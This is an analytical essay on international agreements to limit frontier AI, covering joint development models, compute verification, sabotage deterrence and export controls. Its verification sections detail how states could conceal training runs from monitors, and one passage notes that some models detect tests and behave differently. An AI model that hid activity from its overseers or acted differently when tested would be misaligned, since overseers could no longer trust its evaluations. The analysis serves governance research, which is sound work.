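The two plans would also work differently while in force. Finke assumes a limit on compute but no ban on research. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year, after five years a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what had once taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶, nearly as much as Heron. Efficiency might improve more slowly without large experiments to learn from, but a fixed limit would still weaken every year.

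### Three models for building AI together

States could also try to end the rivalry by sharing the work. Advocates of joint development usually refer to one of three existing organisations.

Twelve governments founded CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, in 1954. Its members share the cost of machines that few could afford alone, each has one vote on its council, and the laboratory publishes its results. An AI laboratory on this model could do alignment research for everyone or build its own AI system. Physicists in member countries kept their national laboratories, and AI companies could likewise keep their own. If the joint laboratory published its methods, those companies could use them in the race to build advanced AI.

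The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. It does not own the power stations it inspects. Under the related Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian technology, while five powers kept their arsenals. An AI agency could offer a similar exchange of access for inspection, and Scher and colleagues propose a version in which only members could own large chip clusters. Each developer would still own its system and choose its goals within the agreed limits. The United States and China might also insist on the privileges of the five nuclear powers, in which case the agreement would not restrain the main race, which is between them.

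Intelsat went further, because its members owned the technology together. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites, and it covered the whole world within five years. Members invested money, received a share of the returns and hired companies to build the satellites. The United States began with about 60% of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of members with another 12.5%. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the British research organisation Forethought, presents Intelsat as a useful addition to models such as CERN, because people will probably use AGI more for commerce than for science or war, but does not claim that it is clearly the better model.

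Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a tentative plan on this history. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The project would own the models and hire one or more companies to develop them. Members would stop training systems with more than 10²⁷ FLOP unless the project approved. That limit is a thousand times the one in Scher and colleagues' draft.

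Votes would be allocated according to shares. The United States would hold 52% and the other founders 15% together, with the rest divided among other countries and investors. The United States could therefore decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, including limits on the AI's goals and when to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but would need the consent of at least five other founders to pass one.

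| | CERN model | IAEA model | Intelsat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the system | The members, if the laboratory builds one | Each developer | The joint organisation |
| Who chooses its goals | The members' council | Each developer, within agreed limits | Member governments, by weighted vote |
| What happens to national projects | They continue | They continue under inspection | Members need permission for the largest training runs |
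| Effect on the race | Small, unless national projects stop | Slows it if the limits are strict | Ends it among members at the frontier |
| Effect on conflicting goals | Small, unless everyone uses the joint system | Little | Reduces them among members |

Shared ownership is the only one of these proposals that deals directly with conflicting goals, and it does so only among those who join. The IAEA model could slow a race between two states, but their systems could still have opposite aims. Shared research could help each state align its system more closely with that state's aims, which is no protection if those aims include defeating the other state.

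Even a project modeled on Intelsat would not cover all AI development. Armed forces built their own satellite systems alongside Intelsat, and under Forethought's plan a member's army could still train a model three times as large as Heron without permission. China could join, but not as a founder, and if it stayed out it would face a richer and more united competitor. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would attempt alone. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for a lead that would let the project slow down at dangerous moments. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a wide lead made the winner more careful, but the plan could also convince China that it had to hurry.

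### Concentration of power

Critics of a halt fear the powers it would give governments. Officials would know where every large group of chips was and could question researchers about their work, and two governments could veto a medium-sized training run in any member country. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and more openness as safeguards. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the world would live with the surveillance for a long time to prevent a concentration of power that might never have occurred.

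A joint project would put the most powerful system in the world under one organisation. Forethought proposes splitting the encrypted model weights among the founders and giving all their leaders access to switches that can shut down the data centres. If one leader could use the switches alone, New Zealand could stop the project whenever it lost a vote. But if several had to agree, they might act too late to stop the United States from seizing the half of the data centres on its territory.

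Intelsat is a somewhat reassuring precedent, since a new agreement in 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40%. But the United States had expected its lead in satellites to shrink, and a country whose lead in AI was growing would have less reason to renegotiate.

The danger also depends on how long any lead would last. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) includes a possible outcome in which competitors soon catch up and governments cope without much trouble. A joint project would concentrate much less power in that case, but states would also have less need for one.

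### Lost benefits

A halt would delay any benefits of more advanced AI. Supporters answer that people could keep using today's systems, and that the draft treaty allows research on particular uses such as drug discovery. These allowances would reduce the loss but not remove it, because a more general system might find treatments that specialised ones miss.

Whether a halt is worth the loss depends on how much it reduces the danger. If, for illustration, superintelligence would prevent 10 million deaths a year, a ten-year halt would mean 100 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the halt would be expected to save more lives than were lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points. A five-point reduction would justify a halt of up to 40 years. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a halt. The case would be weaker if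 alignment research made little progress without stronger models to study, because the danger would be almost the same when the halt ended.

Joint development would give up fewer benefits, but Forethought acknowledges that a large organisation might be slow, incompetent or less inventive than competing companies. The organisation would also need to share its gains widely enough to keep outsiders from building rivals. Forethought's plan reserves a tenth of the shares for countries that stay within the limits on training.

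### Whose values a joint system should serve

To build a joint system, states must agree on what goals an advanced AI should have, which a halt does not require. Forethought proposes that they agree on a few things the system must not do. Under its draft treaty, for example, the AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. This would prevent the most obvious conflict while leaving many moral questions open. American and Chinese models already answer most general moral questions in similar ways, so a common starting point may be easier to find than official statements suggest.

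The same difficulty arises when the system has to act. An AI that advised every member's government would need some position on Taiwan, or on how closely a state may watch its citizens. The members could bar it from such questions, but they would then want other systems for the subjects they were most likely to fight over.

Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies because it expects them to compromise more readily and to demand checks on one another. It admits that this is unjust to most of the world, and the nine founding countries have less than a tenth of the world's people. A UN-led project would have a stronger claim to represent everyone, but it would have to make more concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council. The democracies could probably agree on goals sooner without China, but their system would then be one of two rival systems.

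## How compliance with an agreement could be checked

A state that stops training larger models takes a risk if it cannot tell whether its rival has stopped too. Most detailed proposals for checking would have inspectors track AI chips, because the chips that train a large model fill a building, draw as much electricity as a town and come from very few suppliers. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Searching for a forbidden model directly would be hopeless, because its weights fit on a few storage drives.

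*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considered whether inspectors could track electricity, data or algorithms instead. It concluded that electricity has too many other uses, and that data and algorithms take up too little physical space.

### How many chips a forbidden run would need

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is 40% of its rated speed. There are 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, so a developer who wanted to finish in that time would need

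10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

A state with only 1,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to train a forbidden model, which would be obsolete long before then. Inspectors could therefore overlook a fairly large site without missing a forbidden training run.

Now suppose that developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation:

| | Before the gain (10²⁶ FLOP) | After the gain (10²⁵ FLOP) |
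|---|---|---|
| Chips needed to finish in 90 days | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| Electricity those chips use, with cooling | About 50 megawatts | About 5 megawatts |
| Time needed by 1,000 hidden chips | 8 years | 9½ months |

The electricity figures use an estimate from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts. If the ban stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP, the more efficient run would be legal, although it would produce the kind of model the ban was meant to prevent. To prohibit it, the parties would have to lower the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors would then have to find sites a tenth as large.

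At the recent rate of improvement, about threefold a year, a tenfold gain takes just over two years. A treaty that restricted research might slow this. Parshall uses 50% a year as one assumption, and at that rate a tenfold gain would take nearly six years. More and better chips add to the problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which compute keeps growing, so a country that secretly resumed work would reach the frozen frontier sooner and its rival would have less time to respond. In one example, cooperation can last about 19 months.

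Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold a fixed limit indefinitely, but they think checks could give governments time to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

### Declarations and compute accounting

In the framework by Baker and colleagues, the owners and users of large clusters begin by declaring where their chips are and what they have used them for. "Large" means thousands of advanced chips. The declarations include models, code and data, which owners would submit through technology designed to keep them confidential. Inspectors then have four things to establish:

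1. Nobody has a large cluster missing from the declarations.
2. The declared clusters did no large jobs that their owners left out.
3. The declared jobs took place as described.
4. Those jobs obeyed the rules.

A state that wants to cheat will do so wherever inspection is weakest, so perfect monitoring of declared data centres would be of little use if the state could easily build a secret one.

Inspectors would check for undeclared jobs by compute accounting, which compares the work a cluster's chips could have done with the work its owner declared. A site with 50,000 H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ useful operations in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of that, the remaining 5% is about 8 × 10²⁴. This is less than a tenth of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the owner can't have broken a ban set at that level in that time. But it is almost eight times the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty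 by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors would need much more precise accounts to enforce that limit.

The accounts are useless if the declared jobs are fictitious. Inspectors could pick random segments of a declared training run, repeat them on other machines and check that the results approximately match. They would need the developer's code and data, which a rival state must not be able to steal. Baker and colleagues suggest small "trusted clusters", where inspectors supply and operate the machines while the inspected state controls what information leaves the building. Governments would have to build these clusters first.

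### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each could in principle cover all four tasks, so several together would provide backup.

| Layer | What it observes | What it could miss | Secrets at risk | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data a chip runs | Activity on chips with weak security | Models, code and data, if the protection fails | Early versions exist, but are probably hackable |
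| Network taps | Data moving between chips, or in and out of a site | Work that sends nothing past the tap | Models and users' data, if the tap leaks | Designs |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other physical signals | Jobs smaller than the margin of error | Few from the readings, but many if inspectors repeat the work | Laboratory trials |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Projects with a small, loyal staff | Anything else the employees know | Could start soon |
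| Interviews | What employees reveal when questioned | Employees who lie well | Anything else the employees know | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | Projects with good counter-intelligence | Potentially anything, without consent | In use |

A chip with suitable security features could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of the underlying technology, and Britain's AI safety institute has used it in a trial of confidential tests with Anthropic. This method gives the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in leading companies' products. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a chip they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each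 would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, each side would also have to trust chips designed by the other.

Chips could be built to run a job only with a licence. That would enforce the agreement as well as check compliance, but whoever issued the licences could switch off another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

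**Network taps.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that sits on the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. The device calculates a hash of all the data that passes through. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of the data changes but does not reveal the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the original data. Inspectors can later pick a hash and have the operator submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking.

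They would not need to check every record. If an operator has misreported a fraction *f* of the records, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record 96% of the time, however much data the site handles. The operator can watch the cable to the inspectors and confirm that it carries only hashes. The device could not stop a forbidden job from running inside the building, but it would make it hard to get the results out unnoticed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

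Several trials in 2026 tested whether electrical measurements reveal hidden training. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Tom Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while it did permitted work. A monitor that learned only from these recordings then detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. The monitor can fail without warning if the operator corrupts the original recordings. Inspectors can detect some of these failures by running a known training job and checking whether the monitor reacts. The trial used one chip and a very small model.

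Measuring how much work a chip has done is harder than recognising what kind of work it is. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured older A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work an inspector with a power meter might miss. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out slightly more hidden work than the chip could have done in total in its declared mode. The paper's experiments hid 41% of that amount. If inspectors could also repeat the declared work, and several other strict conditions held, the limit would fall to about 6%. Inspectors cannot yet meet all of those conditions, so compute accounting cannot rely on power meters alone.

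Inspectors may only have access to the power meter for a whole building. In simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), such a meter detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes when the operator did not try to hide them. When the operator used the best concealment the researchers found, it still detected training in at least 87% of day-long observations. In small-scale training, this concealment also roughly doubled to quadrupled the compute needed to reach the same result. Nobody has yet repeated the test in a real data centre.

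People who work on AI models might report violations of an agreement. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. Regular private meetings with inspectors would make it harder for an employer or government to silence them, and both sides could limit the questions to the subject of the agreement. Baker and colleagues warn that employee reports and interviews will become less effective if AI takes over more of the work and fewer people know what a laboratory is doing. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

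Several layers of checks are more useful when they fail independently. If each of the six layers had a 40% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, at least one would catch it 95% of the time. With only the three that rely on people and intelligence, which are the closest to ready, the figure would be 78%. In reality it would be lower, because a small and loyal team could escape all three. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technical tools that do not yet exist in a form governments could use.

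### Hidden chips and small sites

Koopmanschap and Barten instead divide the problem into keeping declared chips under control, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits fall. Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, because these need distinctive cooling equipment. In a test, one program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all those above that size and none of the four below it. In the example, a tenfold gain in efficiency allows a 5-megawatt site, which is below that size, to replace the 50-megawatt one.

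These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, a range that includes the 32,000 in the example. Sales records offer another way to find chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million of the rest. A million H100s could finish the 10²⁶ FLOP run in three days, though the missing chips probably have many owners.

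*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) catalogues possible checks and emphasises tracking chips over looking for the buildings that house them. Inspectors would record each chip at the factory, count it again when it reached a data centre, and use cameras to confirm that it stayed there. They could start with existing technology if governments gave them access. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. The main gap would be chips that companies sold before the agreement.

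A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. Parshall estimated how many American sites inspectors would have to visit to find at least one of them. He looked at sites with 16 chips each, the largest group that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 such sites to finish within two years. About 235,000 places in the country use enough electricity for 16 chips to go unnoticed in the records. If inspectors visit a random fraction *q* of these places, their chance of missing all *m* secret sites is

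(1 − *q*)ᵐ.

If a run used 130 sites, inspectors would have to visit 2.3% of the 235,000 places to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That takes roughly 2,700 visits a year, while the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000. A smaller run is harder to find because it needs fewer sites. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 13, and inspectors would have to make 24,000 visits a year. A tenfold gain in efficiency would therefore require about nine times as many visits. At the speed Parshall assumes, a single site could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, in about two and a half years. Inspectors would have to visit 95% of the places to have a 95% chance of finding it.

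These estimates assume that inspectors always recognise the chips when they see them and that the electricity records are genuine. The second assumption is reasonable for a government policing its own companies, but it is less safe in an agreement between rivals, because the state under inspection would supply the records.

### From an alarm to a finding of breach

Even accurate monitors produce many false alarms if inspectors use enough of them. Kimpson's probe raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, 10,000 probes would raise more than 1,100 an hour, which is probably too many for inspectors to investigate. The day-long test of whole buildings had a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Across 1,000 data centres, that would be about one false alarm a day, which inspectors could probably investigate.

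An alarm should therefore start an inquiry. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then carry out a focused investigation, and if necessary demand more intrusive checks or a temporary shutdown of the cluster. An operator might show that a new customer's job had caused the unusual reading. The parties could treat a refusal to answer as a breach, as is done in nuclear inspections.

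Inspectors would also have to find out who was responsible for a violation. A company might have broken the rules without its government's knowledge, or a customer might have misled a cloud provider. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments and providers to report violations they could reasonably have detected. A government that promptly reported a company would seem less complicit than one that waited for foreign inspectors to find the violation.

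Inspectors can establish the facts, but governments decide how to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council and leaves any penalties to states.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Some agreements would require safety tests, with or without a limit on training. A developer could then pass with one model and give its customers another. Scher and Thiergart identify three requirements for such tests: the model tested must be the one customers receive, the test must not leak either side's secrets, and it must measure what it is meant to measure.

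A secure chip could meet the first two. The developer would load the encrypted model, the inspectors would load their encrypted questions, and the chip would run only a program that both sides had approved. It would then release the result with a hash of the model's weights and code. Chips serving the public would have to produce the same hash. Any further training would change the hash, so inspectors would know the old result no longer applied.

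To confirm that a developer is running only the approved version of a model, inspectors must know about every chip running the model. Otherwise the developer could run the approved version for the public and a different one for its country's army. Scher and Thiergart suggest security strong enough to keep the weights from leaving a monitored data centre. This is impossible for an open-weight model, whose weights are public, so inspectors could only confirm what the developer had released.

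The third requirement depends on the quality of the tests. Some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A matching hash proves only that the two models are identical, so an unreliable test would give the same misleading result for both.

### Progress without new training

Under a limit on training, developers could still get more from existing models by letting them work longer on each problem, running thousands of copies at once or using them for AI research. Rules could cover these uses too, but most monitoring proposals are designed not to interfere with ordinary use.

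One proposal in the catalogue would divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a model's written answers but not the much larger amount of data needed for a big training run. This would require only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. However, a developer could still use all the chips to run AI systems that do research.

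Baker and colleagues would apply their framework to large-scale use of models as well as training. Inspectors could regenerate some of a model's declared answers and check whether the company had applied the required safeguards. But the framework covers only work that needs thousands of chips for months, so inspectors would not see a model being used on a handful of chips, even if it could design a biological weapon.

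### Verifying a system's goals

Inspectors can count a system's chips and estimate how much training it received, but they can't tell from either what the system will try to do. Even if a state let foreign inspectors read every weight, it might still be unable to prove that its system had no intention of harming their country. For the same reason, inspectors could not confirm that a jointly built AI was loyal to no single member, as Forethought's plan would require.

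Inspectors can get some evidence from tests, for example by comparing how hard a system works for different countries. But they could never test every situation, and the most important ones, such as a war, are difficult to simulate convincingly.

Scher and Thiergart discuss training AI systems to follow principles that several states have agreed on, such as refusing to help break a treaty. They think a few years of research could probably make this work for 2024 systems. For much more capable systems, they expect it to be about as hard as alignment.

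States could instead agree on how developers must train their systems. Inspectors could check that a developer had used the agreed data and written principles, and had not secretly added a final round of training. This would expose a government that deliberately trained its AI to favour its own side, but not a goal that the system had acquired by accident, which could happen even if every developer followed the rules.

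## Why states join, stay out or break an agreement

Good inspectors could tell a government whether its rival was keeping an agreement, but the government would first have to want one. A state joins if it expects to be better off inside than outside, and has a reason to leave or cheat once that stops being true. The US government's main alternative to an agreement in late 2026 is to stay ahead in AI.

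### The case for national leadership

President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, Associated Press, 2026) also reports his opposition. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for keeping the technology under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump had already told the United Nations in September that he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026).

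He is open to some safeguards. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* quotes a CBS interview in which he said he didn't mind guardrails, but did not want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind a China that had none. China does regulate AI, but its compulsory checks mostly concern political content, so an American limit on dangerous capabilities might have no Chinese counterpart.

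Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treats the American lead in AI as protection. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He has also said that the lead is why Beijing wants to discuss guardrails at all (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). After the Shenzhen summit he described the lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports.

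Supporters of national leadership can make a stronger argument than fear of second place, which is that a rival could secretly break an agreement and catch up before anyone noticed. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, both countries agree to stop, and China secretly continues at half speed. China would catch up after 16 months. If inspectors took longer than that to notice, the United States would have given up its lead for nothing. Most of the tools for faster detection are not ready.

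The same rules may also restrain the two sides unequally. American companies face courts, journalists, shareholders and employees who can quit and speak out, so a breach by one of them is more likely to become public than a breach by a Chinese state laboratory. An honest signatory could therefore be the only one the agreement restrains.

A developer with a large lead has time to be careful. If it is eight months ahead, it could spend six months on testing and still release first, whereas any delay would put a developer that is level with its rival behind. In several models of AI races, a wide lead makes the winner safer. An agreement that narrowed the gap without stopping the race could therefore make the leader less careful.

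That last argument works only if somebody uses the lead to slow down. The June 2026 executive order asks companies for up to 30 days of early access, which is about an eighth of an eight-month lead, and companies may refuse. Several competing companies also share the lead, so if OpenAI held back a model for six months, Anthropic or Google might overtake it long before DeepSeek did. Only the government could make all of them wait, and that would take binding rules of a kind the administration has ruled out. In September Xinhua reported that several American AI industry leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown, as one would expect if no company could safely slow down alone.

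### Whether winning is worth the risk

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in the interest even of the likely winner. They begin with a view they reject, on which whoever controls AGI first can dominate everyone else. On that view, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They then adjust the payoffs in three steps:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
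|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view they reject | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its supporters think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Racing is more dangerous because aligning a system would remove only one of several risks. Someone could still use the system to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war to prevent its completion, and people could gradually hand over so much work that they lost control without any takeover. Governments would have to deal with these risks through laws and negotiations, which take time. Racing also makes safety research less useful, since a test showing that a model is dangerous helps only if the developer can stop.

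Dominance is doubtful because a small lead in AI may not be enough. The first state to reach a given level of AI might overwhelm a rival that still had today's systems, but not one that was only a few months behind. Military power also depends on large numbers of weapons, which take time to build. Rivals could also steal the leading state's model weights. On a five-level scale of security, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum place AI companies at about level two or three, while only level five would stop the most capable state hackers. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the lead could grow much larger, but humans would also be more likely to lose control of the AI.

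These criticisms alone do not make restraint the better choice. In the third row of the table, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. Only the last step changes this. If mutual restraint is worth 5, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above one in three. If mutual restraint is worth 3.5, that chance must be above two in three. The numbers are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to consider only their order, but they show how much the case for restraint depends on cooperation being both possible and valuable.

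The estimate leaves out the possibility that a race could end in human extinction, which may be much worse than losing to a rival. Including that risk would strengthen the case for restraint. If extinction is that much worse, a race between both states would be worth less than losing, which is valued at 0, and a state would do best to hold back even if its rival raced.

Their argument also applies less to leadership than to racing, which they define as acting mainly to reach AGI before others. A government that kept its lead and used it for caution would not be racing in this sense. But its rival might find the difference hard to see and start racing in response. In 2025 they thought no race to AGI was under way, citing modest government investment, researchers who still moved between countries, and the many open-weight models.

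### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that doesn't trust its rival and doesn't want to race it could threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that no great power would accept a rival's superintelligence, because the system would endanger that power whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it.

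The threatened attacks get steadily more severe. A state would start by spying on the developer's messages and staff. It could then corrupt training data or make chips fail more often, in ways that look like ordinary faults. It would next move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power stations, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could escape by building underground, since construction would take three to five times as long and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees.

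Suppose that a finished project would be worth *V*, that it costs *K*, that a rival would detect it with probability *d* and that an attack would succeed with probability *s*. A state builds only if

(1 − *ds*)*V* > *K*.

If *V* is 100 and *K* is 20, the rival deters the project when *ds* is above 0.8. If *d* and *s* are both 0.9, *ds* is 0.81, which is just enough. If the chance of detection falls to 0.7, the state builds. If the prize doubles to 200, *ds* must be above 0.9 to deter it. Deterrence is therefore weakest when the prize seems greatest, at least if the builder fears only losing its project and not wider retaliation.

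Each state must see enough of the other's work to distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from a data centre that answers customers' questions. Both must also know in advance which projects would provoke an attack and what kind of attack to expect. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it complied, so that no human inspector would learn the site's secrets. States could also put large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

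The threat of sabotage or attack could fail in several ways. Covert sabotage that passes for a software fault avoids a diplomatic crisis, but the victim may not realise it was a warning. If developers become good at stopping hackers, a government would have only missiles left and might fire them at the wrong building. More efficient training would make forbidden projects smaller and harder to find. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that carries out AI research without people, but companies are automating that research gradually, so there may also be no obvious moment to attack.

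Deterrence also requires everyone to believe in the threat before it is tested. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a single leader who did not understand or accept the threat could cause a war. They add that each state would want AI systems trained to fight the other's, which might encourage the systems to seek power. They cannot say whether deterrence would make nuclear escalation more or less likely than an AI race would.

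*Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and because states could not check or enforce it. However, deterrence needs much of the same information as a treaty. The paper argues that the threat of sabotage would give states a reason to accept inspection, since a state could protect its data centre from attack by showing that it is harmless. Deterrence would then help bring states into an agreement. The draft treaty to halt superintelligence already combines deterrence with an agreement by permitting members to attack a project that breaks the rules.

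### Chip export controls

Export controls affect a rival's capabilities more than its goals. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. Investigators suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

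A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At the efficiency assumed for the inspection examples, that many chips could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks but would take more than ten years to complete 10²⁶.

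Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company could not lawfully avoid the limit by splitting a large training run among several. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted.

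The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions. The rule mainly affects Chinese AI companies, chip sellers and the owners of data centres in other countries. It does not in itself give Beijing a reason to sign an agreement, because it does not offer to lift the controls in return for anything. A government could use controls as a bargaining tool by promising more chips in exchange for inspections, but it would have to accept that its rival's computing power would grow.

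Controls can also drive the two countries further apart, because a buyer whose supplier can cut it off at any time has a reason to look for another. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they may buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own "chip stack". He thought they were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne. The controls may not be the reason for this effort, since China might want its own industry anyway, and its government may be discouraging purchases.

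A separate Chinese chip industry would make an agreement harder to verify, because inspectors would need Beijing's permission to count chips made entirely in China. Export controls therefore gain time now but may make later verification harder. That could be a bad trade-off if an agreement is possible within a few years, though the delay may matter more if one is not.

The five newly restricted countries have their own grievance. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters may still supply qualifying American-owned companies there without a licence if they report the sales. A Malaysian data centre could therefore have to wait for approval while an American-owned competitor there did not. Brazil is already a founding member of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, and this treatment gives it another reason to buy from China.

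### Sharing benefits and imposing penalties

In the first row of the table above, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. If racing brought a penalty worth more than 1, two states that were both holding back would have no reason to start racing. A penalty above 2 would make restraint the better choice even against a racing rival. A reward of the same size for restraint would have the same effects. Rewards cost money even when every state complies, whereas the threat of penalties costs little unless a state breaks the rules. But if both great powers race, other countries would have to impose the penalties.

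The Montreal Protocol restricted its members' trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with countries outside the agreement, so a country that stayed out risked losing suppliers and customers. In 1990, richer members also agreed to create a fund to pay for poorer members to change their factories. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. However, the chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and no company can offer a safe substitute for superintelligence.

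**Shared benefits** are most likely to attract countries that have no frontier developer, which could gain chips, medical research or reliable access to foreign models. They would mean much less to the United States, which already has these things. They might interest China if they included advanced chips, but those chips could also help China race toward advanced AI. Shared benefits can also divide states if the United States and China each reserve them for their own partners, because small countries would then be choosing a supplier instead of joining a common agreement.

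Trade penalties work best against countries that need the punishing states more than those states need them. A coalition could probably stop a small country from hosting secret data centres by cutting off its chips, but it would have far more trouble stopping the United States or China. Seth reports that Bessent warned in June of retaliation against any attempt to "weaponise supply chains", and China could also retaliate. A dispute over AI could then become a wider trade war, which would give both countries more reason to make everything themselves.

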